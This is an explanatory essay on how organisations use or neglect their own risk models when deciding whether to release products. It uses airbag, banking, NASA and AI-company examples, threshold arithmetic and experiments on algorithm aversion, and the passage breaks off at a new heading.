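# How organisations use and neglect their own risk models when deciding whether to release

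## Internal risk models and what counts as using them

Organisations that sell, launch or operate something dangerous usually estimate the danger first. A bank estimates how many of its borrowers will default, an engineering firm calculates how often a part will break, and an AI company tests whether its new system could help someone build a weapon. Whoever then decides whether to go ahead quite often ignores the estimate. Kaplan and Mikes (2016), in *Risk Management—the Revealing Hand*, report that in the many man-made disasters they had studied, warning signs had reached operators and decision-makers beforehand. They see the main failure as not acting on this mounting evidence, though they concede that hindsight makes such evidence look clearer than it was.

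Two makers of car airbags show the difference. A small canister called the inflator fills an airbag by burning propellant very fast. In the late 1990s the Japanese supplier Takata began designing inflators around ammonium nitrate, a cheap compound that moisture and temperature changes can break down. General Motors asked its existing supplier, the Swedish-American company Autoliv, to match Takata's price or risk losing the business. Autoliv's chemists took Takata's airbags apart and fired a mock inflator of the same type. It blew the test fixture to pieces, and Autoliv declined to make that type of inflator. Former Autoliv scientists tell this story in the Anchorage Daily News' *The quest to save a few dollars per air bag* (2016).

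According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Takata Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $1 Billion*, Takata admitted that it had known from about 2000 that some of its inflators missed the carmakers' specifications and that some had ruptured in testing. It sold them anyway, with reports that omitted the ruptures. By August 2016, Takata's inflators had killed at least 14 people and injured more than 100.

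The evidence about Takata is stronger than the evidence about Autoliv. It comes from admissions in a criminal case, while the account of Autoliv relies on what its former scientists remembered almost twenty years later, when refusing looked wise. Autoliv declined to comment, and a Honda spokesman denied that anyone in the industry understood the risk in the late 1990s.

### The terms

An internal risk model is any explicit estimate an organisation makes of how likely, or how bad, a harm from its own decision is. Autoliv's laboratory verdict counts as one, but an executive's private unease does not, because nobody else can inspect or challenge it. Bankers use the word more narrowly. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued in April 2026, limits "model" to complex quantitative methods and excludes simple arithmetic.

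A release decision is a decision to launch, deploy or keep in service something that could cause serious harm. Keeping a product in service matters as much as launching it. Takata's executives kept withholding test data after inflators had begun to rupture in cars on the road, and each further month of sales was also a release decision.

A gate is a rule that stops or delays release when the model gives a stated result, unless the organisation meets stated conditions. The conditions can be demanding. A third airbag supplier, TRW, used ammonium nitrate for a time, but it freeze-dried the compound, fitted a pressure-release valve and welded the inflators airtight. The safeguards cost too much, and TRW phased the propellant out in 2006. A recommendation is weaker than a gate because somebody more senior can decline it. Kaplan and Mikes describe how risk staff at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory,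 which runs NASA's uncrewed missions, help decide whether projects go forward, and how they give a final recommendation before launch.

An override is a decision that goes against the recommendation of a risk model or the people who maintain it. Releasing a product despite a warning is an override, and so is a cautious manager's decision to hold one back after a good result.

An organisation can launch despite a known risk without overriding its risk model. Every decision-maker has a decision threshold, the probability of harm above which they would not launch, whether or not anyone has written it down. If a launch brings a gain *G* and the harm would cost *H*, the expected result of launching is *G − pH*, which turns negative once the probability *p* exceeds *G/H*. With a gain of $10 million and a possible harm of $1 billion, the threshold is 1%. A manager who accepts an estimate of 0.5%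 and launches has used the model. One can still object to the threshold, or to a manager who counts only the company's own losses in *H*, but neither objection implies that the manager overrode the model.

### The range of models

- Probabilistic risk assessment multiplies the chances of component failures. If a pump fails once in 100 demands and its backup once in 50, both fail once in 5,000, so long as no single event, such as a flood, can disable the two together. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe how nuclear engineers combine fault trees, which run backwards from an accident to its causes, with event trees, which run forwards from a first failure to its possible outcomes.
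- Engineering simulation calculates how a design will behave under heat, load or pressure that nobody wants to try out on customers.
- A bank's loss model multiplies the probability that a borrower defaults by the share of the debt the bank would then lose and by the amount outstanding. For a $1 million loan with a 2% chance of default and a 40% loss, the expected loss is $8,000.
- Staff forecasts put a figure or a rank on the judgement of people who know the work. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the electricity company Hydro One both kept "top-10" lists of risks that their staff had ranked by judgement.
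- AI capability evaluations test whether a system can do something dangerous, and the company compares the result with a threshold.

Internal risk models differ greatly in how far anyone can check them. A bank can compare its credit model's predictions with thousands of actual defaults. An AI evaluation measures what a system can do, not how likely it is that anyone will be harmed, and Ziosi and colleagues found little research that explicitly estimates the risks of advanced AI. An organisation with a weak model has better reasons to depart from it, but it can also more easily use the model's weakness as an excuse.

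### What counts as use

Bank supervisors have defined in unusual detail what counts as using a risk model. Under the international rules of the Basel Committee, a body of banking supervisors, a bank with permission can use its own loss estimates to determine how much capital it must hold against losses. A bank may therefore be tempted to show the supervisor a model that understates its losses and run the business on a more accurate one. To prevent this, the Basel Committee (2022) requires that the estimates "play an essential role" in credit approval, risk management, the internal allocation of capital and corporate governance, and it does not accept a system that exists only to satisfy the rule.

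Supervisors call this the use test, and the Basel Committee's *Credit risk* (2026) gives the reasoning. A bank has a reason to make a figure small if it calculates it only for its supervisor, but using the same figure to lend and set prices gives it a reason to get it right. The Committee allows other considerations, so "essential" need not mean exclusive or even primary. Supervisors look for evidence that the bank uses the estimates in planning, in handling loans and in reports to management. They also expect people inside the bank to challenge the estimates, on the theory that staff who depend on a number will complain when it is wrong.

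Similarly, an organisation deciding whether to release uses its risk model if the result has a real chance of changing what it does, and otherwise neglects it. A company that would have launched whatever the result has therefore neglected its model even if the result was favourable. Outsiders won't notice this neglect, because the decision is consistent with the result. Counting only the cases where decisions visibly conflict with estimates therefore probably underestimates how often organisations neglect their models.

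### Four forms of neglect

A hypothetical company makes a battery that hangs on a garage wall. It has a simulation that estimates the chance of a unit catching fire within ten years, and a company rule forbids sale if that chance exceeds 1 in 100,000. When run in full, the simulation gives 4 in 100,000.

The battery maker may not have time to run its full simulation. If the simulation takes six weeks and the launch is eight days away, the engineers might run only the mild-weather case and report no problem. This becomes neglect if the company presents the eight-day run to the board as if it were the six-week one. Haste alone is not neglect. The Federal Reserve's guidance accepts that an urgent business need may force a bank to use a model before it has been fully validated, and recommends telling those concerned about the model's limitations and perhaps restricting its use.

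Engineers may also do the full run without the result reaching the people who decide. The figure is in an appendix to a report for the head of product, whose slide for the board describes fire risk as "in line with expectations". This can happen without anyone lying. Managers can also block concerns more directly. A former Takata engineer said that when he questioned managers in 2001 about rigged leak tests, they told him "not to come back to any more meetings".

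In another version, the board sees the figure and dismisses it without reasons. One director remarks that the safety team always exaggerates, the others nod, and the minutes record an approval. The director may be right, but no one has checked whether the team's past estimates of fire risk were too high.

The last form leaves the cleanest records, because the company changes the model or the threshold until it permits release and can then truthfully claim to have respected its gate. The engineers rerun the simulation on the assumption that every garage has a ventilation fan, the chance drops to 0.9 in 100,000, and the battery passes. Or, a week after the bad result arrives, management raises the limit to 5 in 100,000. The former Takata engineer described a physical version of this. Inspectors found leaks by putting helium into an inflator and checking whether it escaped, so workers retested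 leaking inflators until no helium remained, then passed them and gave them new bar codes. The engineer spoke anonymously, and his court testimony was not public at the time. The Basel Committee requires banks to monitor excluded variables and altered inputs as well as open overrides, which makes sense because doctoring a model's input can lead to the same loan as ignoring its output.

### Telling neglect from a justified override

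The engineers may have been right about the fans. Models leave things out, so an organisation that followed every result mechanically would make a different set of mistakes. The Basel Committee accepts that scoring models generally use only part of the available information. It therefore requires banks to use human judgement to weigh what the model leaves out, and to have written guidance on how to combine the two. Kaplan and Mikes give an example from the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The investment bank Goldman Sachs stopped relying on value-at-risk, a statistical estimate of how much a portfolio might lose, once losses occurred far more often than the model had predicted. It used daily market valuations of its subprime holdings instead.

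To judge whether an override was of this kind, an outsider can first ask whether the decision-makers had evidence that wasn't in the model. A discovery by the battery engineers that the simulation assumes an older cell chemistry would be such evidence. A launch date or a director's confidence is not evidence about fires. Double counting is harder to spot. If the engineers used two years of trials without a fire to build the simulation, the 4 in 100,000 estimate already includes those trials, so citing them as a reason to override it would count them twice.

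It also matters whether anyone wrote the reasons down before the outcome was known, because one outcome is weak evidence of whether a decision was good. Suppose the battery maker ignores its simulation and sells 10,000 units, and the simulation was exactly right. The expected number of fires is 0.4, and the chance of no fire is about 67%. If there is no fire, the board will look vindicated, and its members can then supply whatever reasons fit. Banks make enough loans to judge their overrides by results. The Basel Committee requires them to identify overrides and track their performance separately, which over time shows whether the officers who overruled the model did better than it. A company with one big launch a year cannot build up a record like that, so the dated memo matters more.

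It is hardest to establish whether people would have raised the same doubt about a favourable result. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed in *Considering the opposite* that several biases in judgement come from failing to consider possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. This can easily happen in release decisions. In its guidance, the Federal Reserve notes approvingly that business managers may question a model's methods, particularly when the results are unexpected. Their questions do improve models, but if they question only unwelcome results, the organisation corrects only the errors that made results look unfavourable. For example, if an unsafe design has a one-in-ten chance of passing a test by luck, a team that repeats every failed test, up to five attempts in all, will get a pass about 41% of the time.

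Nobody can observe what would have happened, but an observer can count how often the organisation rechecked results it liked. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026, recommends "effective challenge" as a safeguard, meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get things changed. Under the guidance, supervisors will not criticise banks for departing from its recommendations.

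Goldman Sachs had good evidence for doubting its model, since the model did not yet reflect the losses. The published account is little help in establishing when those doubts arose, because Kaplan and Mikes draw on an interview with two of the bank's executives in February 2010, when the course of the crisis was already known. It counts in the bank's favour that the model was making its position look too safe, since doubts about a model deserve more suspicion when they support going ahead with a launch.

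### The vocabulary of AI release

AI companies use the term "capability evaluation" for a test of whether an AI system can do something dangerous. Testers might have the system try to break into a practice computer network, or run an uplift study, which measures how much further people get towards a harmful goal with the system's help. A poor score is hard to interpret because the system may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to draw it out, a problem called under-elicitation.

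A safety framework is a company's published set of rules linking evaluation results to required safeguards and release decisions. Ziosi and colleagues found that some companies treat crossing a capability threshold as a reason to withhold release or stop development, while others treat it as a requirement to adopt stricter safeguards and security. Under the second approach, a worrying evaluation seldom decides whether to release the model. The decision depends instead on whether the new safeguards are good enough, which is often harder to measure. The same review found that companies often leave out a safety margin for testing errors. It also draws a contrast with aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

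A system card is the report a company publishes with a model, giving its evaluation results and safeguards. It is often outsiders' main source on how the framework worked in a particular case. But the company writes it, and a model it holds back may never get one. The Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back a model. Some companies also write safety cases for particular risks. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in a given setting. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases can falsely reassure people when nobody has a full list of the hazards.

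AI companies also decide whether to release models to their own staff, who often use the most advanced systems before customers do. Ziosi and colleagues note that far less is known about how companies approve this internal use than about how they approve public launches. Anthropic has acknowledged that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe, according to Business Today's *Stop training new models*.

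Evidence about how organisations treat their models comes from several kinds of source, and they mislead in different ways.

| Kind of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Theory | Explains why neglect could happen, but gives no rate, and can often account for the opposite outcome too |
| Experiments | Volunteers with little at stake stand in for executives with careers and money at stake |
| Accident inquiries | Investigators know the ending, and seldom examine the overrides that ended well |
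| Company records | Staff choose which cases to override, so those cases differ from the rest, and a refused loan never shows whether it would have defaulted |
| AI companies' own documents | The company that wants to release also runs the tests and chooses what to publish |
| Insider accounts | Each witness saw part of the process, may hold a grievance or a stake, and often speaks anonymously |
| Outside audits and law | Auditors depend on the access they get, and a company can satisfy a rule on paper without letting the model affect the decision |

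## Theories of why organisations set their own models aside

An organisation can ignore a warning from its own risk model and still act in its own interest if others would bear part of the damage. Suppose releasing a product would earn a company 100 units of money, and an accident would do 10,000 units of damage. If the company counted all the damage, its decision threshold would be 1%, meaning it would release only if the probability of an accident were below that. But other people usually bear part of the damage because of insurance, bankruptcy law and victims who never sue. If the company bears only 20% of it, an accident costs the company 2,000 units and its threshold rises to 5%.

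Competition can raise the threshold further. Suppose a rival would cause the same harm with probability 0.6 if the company held back. Holding back then spares the company only 40% of its expected loss, and the threshold rises to 12.5%.

### A threshold the alarm cannot reach

To get the general formula, let *B* be the benefit of release, *L* the total loss from an accident, *s* the share of that loss the company bears, and *p* the probability that the release causes an accident. Let *q* be the probability that someone else would cause the same harm if the company held back. Releasing is worth *B − psL* to the company. Holding back is worth *−qpsL*, because the accident may happen anyway. Releasing is therefore the better choice for the company as long as *B* exceeds *(1 − q)psL*. The two options are equal at the threshold, p*:

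p* = B / ((1 − q) s L)

The discount for rivals is easy to abuse. It makes sense only for losses the company would suffer no matter who caused the accident, such as those from a ban on the whole industry. Court damages fall on whoever released the product, so *q* should be zero for them. The discount also assumes that a second release adds no danger.

Suppose the company has a warning model, and 0.5% of the products the company considers would cause an accident. The model flags 90% of these dangerous products, but also 10% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 products, 500 are dangerous, and the model flags 450 of them along with 9,950 safe ones. A flagged product therefore has a 4.3% chance of being dangerous (450 in 10,400), compared with 0.06% for an unflagged one (50 in 89,600).

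At a 1% threshold the model is useful, even though about 96% of its alarms are false. Without it the company would release everything, because 0.5% is below 1%. An alarm reverses that decision, because releasing a flagged product earns 100 but carries an expected loss of 433. An executive who has sat through twenty alarms may still decide that the model is useless. Kaplan and Mikes describe managers who treat red flags as false alarms and so accept growing danger without knowing it. In this example such managers would be right about 96% of the alarms, but ignoring them would still be a bad decision if all the harm counts.

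At a 5% threshold the same alarm changes nothing, because 4.3% is below it. No result the model can produce would stop the company, so the company neglects its model however carefully it reads the output. It also has no financial reason to behave differently. Stopping at every alarm would raise the average value of a release decision from 50 to 84.6 if everyone's losses are counted, but lower it from 90 to 88.6 if the company counts only its own share of them.

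If a slightly better model cut the false alarm rate from 10% to 8%, the risk after an alarm would be about 5.4%, and the company would stop. That improvement would be worth 36.6 per decision to everyone together but only 0.6 to the company, so the company might reasonably assign its engineers to other work.

The formula applies to individuals too. A product manager whose bonus depends on the launch, and who will probably have changed jobs before any accident, has a higher threshold than the company does.

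### Why build a model that cannot change the decision

Threshold arithmetic alone can't explain why a company with a 5% threshold would pay for this model. Organisations often pay for information they don't use, and Feldman and March (1981) tried to explain why in *Information in organizations as signal and symbol*. *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012), a post on the management blog Eight to Late, quotes their description of people at work: "They ask for reports and do not read them." Their main explanation is that gathering information shows competence. Colleagues and superiors take a thick report as evidence that someone made the decision properly, whether or not the report affected it.

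They also give less flattering reasons, as Eight to Late recounts. The people who collect information are often not the people who use it, so nobody checks whether it is relevant. Decision-makers know that others will judge them in hindsight, so they collect more information than they need to try to anticipate everything. People also slant information to win arguments, and decision-makers who know this stop taking it at face value.

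Distrust of this sort can lead an organisation to ignore a sound model. Suppose a director believes that the safety team flags half of all safe products to protect itself. The director would take an alarm to mean a risk of 0.9% and would release the product even if the maximum acceptable risk were 1%. If the team actually flags only 10% of safe products, the director has released the product because of a mistaken belief about the team, not out of greed.

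Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, examined outside pressure on organisations. Laws, professions and public opinion set expectations about what a responsible organisation looks like, such as having a safety department and using approved technical methods. Meeting these expectations brings legitimacy and resources and helps protect against claims of negligence, whether or not it improves the work. But following them strictly can interfere with the work. Organisations resolve this conflict by keeping the formal rules while letting daily practice differ from them, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

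In the release example, decoupling might mean that a safety committee meets every month, records each alarm and signs a form, while a sales committee that never receives the form sets the launch date. This can happen without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan stress that decoupled organisations run on good faith, with people assuming that their colleagues do their jobs properly. Inspection threatens that assumption, so the organisation keeps it rare or ceremonial. Accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often go along with this by accepting credentials at face value. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether the arrangement does harm overall, and thought it might serve some organisations well in the long run.

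Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mostly where outsiders find output hard to judge, as in schools. A model of rare accidents may go decades without the kind of test that every loan gives a bank's credit model, so on this theory it is much more likely to become decoupled. They also proposed an experiment directly relevant to risk models, testing whether banks would lend more to firms whose plans included econometric projections.

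Clarke (2001), in *Mission Improbable*, uses the term "fantasy documents" for plans that could not work even if everyone followed them. His cases include the oil industry's plans for cleaning up a huge spill in Prince William Sound, Alaska, written before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground there in 1989. Nobody had experience of a spill that large, and the plans combined guesses based on smaller clean-ups, most of which had failed. The plans nevertheless reassured people that experts were in control. Clarke and Perrow studied the Shoreham nuclear power station on Long Island and argued that organisations use such plans to justify complex systems to themselves as well as to outsiders. If they are right, the plans may also mislead the organisations' own managers.

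A risk model for an unprecedented accident has a similar weakness, because someone has to guess the base rate. The 4.3% in the example assumes a base rate of 0.5%. If the true rate is 0.05%, an alarm means a risk of only 0.45%, and even a company that counts all the harm should release. If it is 5%, an alarm means a risk of 32%, and even a company with a threshold of 12.5% should stop. Whoever picks the base rate may therefore settle the decision before anyone runs a test.

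### Calculation or drift

A company that sees a 4.3% risk and releases because its own threshold is 5% fits what sociologists call the "amoral calculator" model, in which decision-makers knowingly weigh what they stand to gain and lose by breaking a safety norm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed a rival account from her study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had openly documented seal damage on earlier flights. As *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises her account, people accept a small departure from a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and they come to regard the departure as normal. Those who eventually approve the fatal decision are competent and sincerely believe it is safe.

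The two accounts predict different records. Managers in a calculating organisation know the danger, so one would look for cost comparisons and for a gap between what they knew and what they told outsiders. Takata, which omitted ruptured airbag inflators from its reports to carmakers, left a record of this kind. In an organisation that has normalised a fault, staff see nothing to hide, so they tend to record the anomaly openly, sign to accept it each time, and cite earlier successes among their reasons. A calculating organisation with good legal advice might keep no record at all, since a court can use a written risk estimate against it.

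The drift can start with little luck. If the company releases after ten alarms in a row, each with a 4.3% risk, the chance that nothing goes wrong is about 64%. Ten clean releases are weak evidence of safety, so Barkett and colleagues seem to go slightly too far when they call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that the alarms are right and that flagged products carry only the ordinary 0.5% risk. After the ten clean releases, they should still give the alarms a 40% chance of being right. The next flagged product would then carry a risk of about 2%, twice the threshold of a company that counts all the harm. Normalisation happens when people treat that modest update as proof that the alarms are wrong.

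The remedy depends on whether the cause lies in individuals or in the structure around them. Kaplan and Mikes describe normalisation as a bias of fast, intuitive thinking, to which managers under time pressure are especially prone. On that view, careful discussion of risk should help. Vaughan attributes normalisation to organisational structure and culture, which give careful people reassuring information. In that case, discussing the information carefully may just make them more confident.

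Barkett and colleagues draw four mechanisms from this literature and argue that all four are at work in AI companies. The first is production pressure, which makes safety checks look like delays, until the people urging caution have to prove that a release is unsafe, when the burden should be on others to show it is safe. The second is the false assurance that each uneventful release gives about the next one. In AI, good benchmark scores add to it. The third is "structural secrecy", Vaughan's term for how an ordinary division of labour keeps safety information from people with the authority to act. For example, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which partly melted down in 1979, had grown used to handling small anomalies informally, without systematic reports. The fourth is the erosion of independent oversight, as regulators and companies come to trust each other instead of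 checking. AI companies have little independent oversight to begin with, because they mostly define, run and enforce their own evaluations.

A company could follow every step of its safety framework and still drift, because drift happens through the procedures themselves. The company would not need to break its rules if each revision made them slightly easier to satisfy.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their analogy has limits. They chose their three disasters, Challenger, Three Mile Island and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, because investigators had documented them thoroughly. The cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. Barkett and colleagues also cite a systematic review of 33 studies, which found signs of the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. That makes the pattern look general, although researchers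 who look for normalised deviance in dangerous industries are likely to find some, even in firms that never have an accident.

Their caveats about AI are more serious. An engineer can inspect a worn seal and measure the damage, whereas it is often unclear whether odd behaviour in an AI system is a warning. AI companies also employ large safety teams and publish research on these risks, which makes them far more self-aware than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. They reply that awareness does not prevent drift while the underlying structure stays the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. They count it as another weakness that the paper treats companies and states as much the same kind of competitor. They also concede that departing safety researchers and rewritten safety policies are consistent with normalisation, but also with organisations learning under difficult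 conditions.

### Shared denial

The economist Roland Bénabou built a mathematical model in which a group can deny bad news as soon as it arrives, whereas normalisation takes time and a run of good luck. In the model, described in *Groupthink* (2013), everyone receives the same public signals and chooses how to interpret and remember them. Expecting a disaster is unpleasant, so people have a motive to explain the signals away, even though doing so leads them to worse decisions.

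Whether denial spreads depends on how it affects other people in the company. If employees hold the company's shares and some of them ignore an alarm, an accident becomes more likely, and the shares look worse to anyone who faces the facts. Facing the facts becomes more painful, so more people stop doing it. If one person's denial instead benefits the others, perhaps because overconfidence makes that person work harder on a shared project, the truth becomes easier to bear and the others have less reason to deny it. Bénabou called the contagious case "Mutually Assured Delusion" in a 2009 version of the paper. Denial can spread this way even if nobody has private information or gains a strategic advantage by agreeing with colleagues.

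The model also predicts that realism and delusion spread downwards from leaders. This makes sense if a boss's mistakes harm subordinates more than subordinates' mistakes harm the boss. Staff could therefore believe whatever the chief executive believes, even if the organisation has an excellent warning model and sends every alarm to all of them.

Optimism can be useful. *Groupthink* separates useful morale from harmful delusion, which leaves organisations with a dilemma over how much dissent to allow. The economist Albert Hirschman went further and defended a degree of blindness to difficulties. Kaplan and Mikes recount his argument that people underestimate the difficulties of a project and their ability to solve them, so not dwelling on the dangers can lead them to take on worthwhile projects they would otherwise have refused. He called this the Hiding Hand.

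Hirschman was thinking of cautious public officials. Gentry Lee, chief system engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, thought he had the opposite problem, because his engineers were brilliant and had seldom failed at anything. NASA's head, Daniel Goldin, had said in 1992 that a record of 20 successes in 20 projects would prove the agency was too cautious. Accepting some failures may be sensible for uncrewed probes, because the agency bears most of the loss itself. The Hiding Hand is much harder to defend when the harm falls on people who never agreed to the project.

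### Warnings that do not reach the top

A board can also release a dangerous product because nobody told it about the model's alarm. Suppose three layers of management separate the engineers from the board, and each layer passes on an alarm 70% of the time. Only 34% of alarms then reach the board, which will probably take silence for an all-clear. But the risk when the board hears nothing is about 0.36%, six times the 0.06% risk when the model has actually given an all-clear.

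Choo (2008), in *Organizational disasters*, describes this problem as "risk denial", in which people register a warning, often in a formal report, but discount it. Choo distinguishes it from two similar problems. In an "epistemic blind spot", people don't recognise the warning because it doesn't fit what they already believe. In a "structural impediment", people recognise the warning but rules and roles hinder the response, as when NASA managers refused requests for images of the damaged shuttle Columbia partly because the requests had not come through the proper channels.

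The collapse of the merchant bank Barings shows why the distinction matters. In mid-1994 internal auditors reported that Nick Leeson, who ran its futures business in Singapore, controlled both the trading and the office that processed and recorded the trades. They recommended separating the two roles. According to Choo, the investment bank's chief executive, finance director, chief operating officer and head of treasury and risk all saw the report. Leeson still held both roles in February 1995, when his losses of about $1 billion from unauthorised trading bankrupted the bank. A better reporting channel would not have helped, because these managers had already seen the report. Choo says they failed to act partly because they saw Leeson as a star who would win them profits in new markets.

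The sociologist Barry Turner, whose work Choo summarises, read 84 British accident inquiry reports and found long periods before the disasters in which people missed or misread warnings. In some cases the important information was buried in irrelevant material, and in others it arrived only after the crisis had begun. Because inquiries follow disasters, they provide little evidence of how many similar warnings people missed in organisations that had no disaster.

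### Races between developers

The threshold formula treats *q*, the probability that a rival would cause the harm anyway, as fixed, but the rival is making the same calculation. Suppose two companies each bear 20% of the loss, whoever causes it, and are deciding whether to release a product with a 10% chance of an accident. If each expects the other to hold back, both have a threshold of 5% and both hold back. If each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will cause the same harm, both have a threshold of 12.5% and both release. Either expectation tends to be self-fulfilling, even if both companies have excellent risk models that put the chance of an accident at 10%.

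In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a more extreme contest, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. They calculated the equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own level of precaution. They found that adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can make disaster more likely, especially if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill.

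Information, including what teams know about each other, can make the race more dangerous. A company that learns its competitor is only weeks behind has a reason to raise its estimate of *q*, and with it the risk it will accept. Transparency alone may therefore not make developers cautious, which is one reason some people propose limits that all developers would share.

The abstract race model assumes that being first brings an enormous prize, but it leaves out real companies' fear of lawsuits, regulators and customers leaving after an accident. Executives can also use a race as a convenient excuse. When they say that a rival would have done the same thing, they are making a claim about *q*, but few of them publish an estimate of it.

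### Observations that would tell the theories apart

Several of these theories can be true of one company at once. They still predict different records, and different responses when something changes.

| Theory | Records one would expect | Change that should alter decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation with a high threshold | Managers accept the risk estimate and weigh it against profit | The company has to bear more of the loss |
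| Signal, symbol or decoupling | Reports arrive after the decision, or nobody opens them | Outsiders inspect decisions as well as paperwork |
| Normalisation of deviance | Repeated open approvals that cite earlier successes | Each release needs fresh evidence of safety |
| Collective denial | Everyone received the warning, and views follow the leader's | A new or newly convinced leader |
| Blocked communication | The alarm is in engineers' files but not in board papers | Engineers report directly to the board |
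| Race | Caution falls when rivals appear to be close | Credible proof that rivals will hold back too |

A change in liability would be an especially good test. If the law raised the company's share of the loss from 20% to 25%, its threshold would fall from 5% to 4%, and a calculating company would start acting on the 4.3% alarm. A company that had normalised the alarm would still ignore it, because its staff believe the risk is far below 4%. An investigator should also ask what probability the decision-makers gave at the time. Calculators accept their model's estimate but disagree with the public about how much risk is acceptable, whereas people in denial or drift don't believe the estimate.

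Giving the board every alarm directly would help distinguish blocked communication from most of the other explanations. If the board's decisions changed, the channel was probably the problem. If they didn't, the board may have a high threshold for acting, or it may not believe the alarms. Its stated probabilities would again help to show which.

For AI companies, Barkett and colleagues propose comparing successive versions of safety policies with the events around them. Revisions should follow new safety information if a company is learning, and competitive events if it is normalising deviance. Outsiders could do this now because the policies are public and dated. The test has trouble distinguishing normalisation from a race, in which a company deliberately accepts more risk because a rival has caught up, since either could lead the company to loosen its rules after the rival's launch. A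 rival's launch can also provide safety information if a similar system has been in public use for months without apparent harm. Anyone applying the test would therefore also need to consider the company's stated reasons for each revision and any internal risk estimates from before the rival's launch.

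## Experiments on advice, near misses and deliberate ignorance

A manager who sets a risk model aside may distrust it, profit from ignoring it, or never have understood it, and the company's records often look the same in all three cases. Experimenters can separate these explanations by paying people only for accuracy and telling them how good a model is. Many people still reject the model under these conditions. The experiments are less realistic than company decisions, however, because most of the volunteers were students or online workers who could earn only a few dollars and had no boss or launch date.

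### Losing faith in a model that makes mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people in a Wharton business school laboratory acted as admissions officers, using application details of real MBA students to predict how each had ranked among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the results of 15 forecasts by the model, 15 of their own, both, or neither. For the next ten forecasts, everyone chose whether to be paid for the model's accuracy or their own, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

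The model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for people's own. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, and even they were less likely to choose it.

The effect also appeared when people chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts, and when they ranked US states by number of airline passengers, a task in which human forecasters made nearly twice the model's error. The size of the effect varied a lot, from a correlation of 0.38 in the first study to 0.23 in the study with strangers' forecasts and only 0.12 and 0.15 in the two airline studies. These correlations are converted from the published test statistics. A value of 0 would mean that seeing both sets of results made no difference to the choice, and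 1 would mean that it fully determined it.

Some of the lost confidence was reasonable, because the model did much worse than people expected. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got six. But the same people expected to get about 17 right themselves and got two. People who had seen both perform still expected the model to do better than they would, yet many chose their own forecasts. Even among participants who thought the model would make more perfect forecasts than they would, 55% chose it after seeing it perform, compared with 63% of those who had not.

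A manager might treat a risk model the same way. Accidents are rare, so nearly all the mistakes the manager sees will be false alarms, even if the model is worth following. Nobody notices when it correctly clears a safe product, so the manager may stop using it long before it can be right about something important.

Applying this result to companies is an extrapolation, because participants got feedback within minutes on a question with a known answer, while a company that obeys an alarm usually never learns whether the product was dangerous. But the difference in pay makes the result more worrying. Participants had no reason to want the model to be wrong and lost money by distrusting it, whereas a manager with a launch bonus may gain from doing so.

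### Letting people adjust the forecast

In later experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*) let some participants alter the model's forecasts, while others had to use the forecasts unchanged or not at all. Participants chose before using the model, but the researchers told them all its average error.

| Task | Participants | Chose the model when they could not change it | Chose it when they could make limited changes |
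|---|---|---|---|
| Students' maths results, in a laboratory | 288 | 32% | 73–76% |
| States' airline passengers, online | 1,040 | 47% | 75–77% |
| Students' maths results, online | 816 | 47% | 68–71% |

The amount of control hardly affected whether people chose the model. In the last of these studies, 71% chose it when they could move each forecast by up to ten percentiles, and 68% when they could move each by only two. People in the laboratory who were allowed to move forecasts by up to ten percentiles moved them by only 4.7 on average.

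The form of control did matter. In the airline task, some participants could overrule ten of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount. They chose the model as readily as people who could only adjust each forecast slightly, but they made larger changes, and as a group they forecast no better than people who had been offered a fixed model. This counts against letting managers follow a model most of the time but overrule it freely in cases they choose.

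Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the comparison with 280 people predicting hourly bicycle rentals. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. People were again more willing to use the model when they could adjust it. Showing them charts of how the model used temperature, time of day and other factors had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. Explaining a risk model to executives may therefore do less to increase its use than its builders hope. Adjusting the rental model sometimes improved accuracy, as 68 participants predicted more accurately than the model and 67 of them had seen its predictions.

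Copying this remedy in a release gate would be risky. Moving a student's forecast by two percentiles barely reduces accuracy, because the score depends on the average error. At a gate, a small change can reverse the decision. If a company forbids sale above a fire risk of 1 in 100,000 and the simulation gives 1.02 in 100,000, lowering the estimate by 2% allows the sale. A company could get some of the benefit at less risk by letting managers adjust estimates only upwards, or by recording their adjustments and applying the gate to the original figure.

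### When people prefer the algorithm

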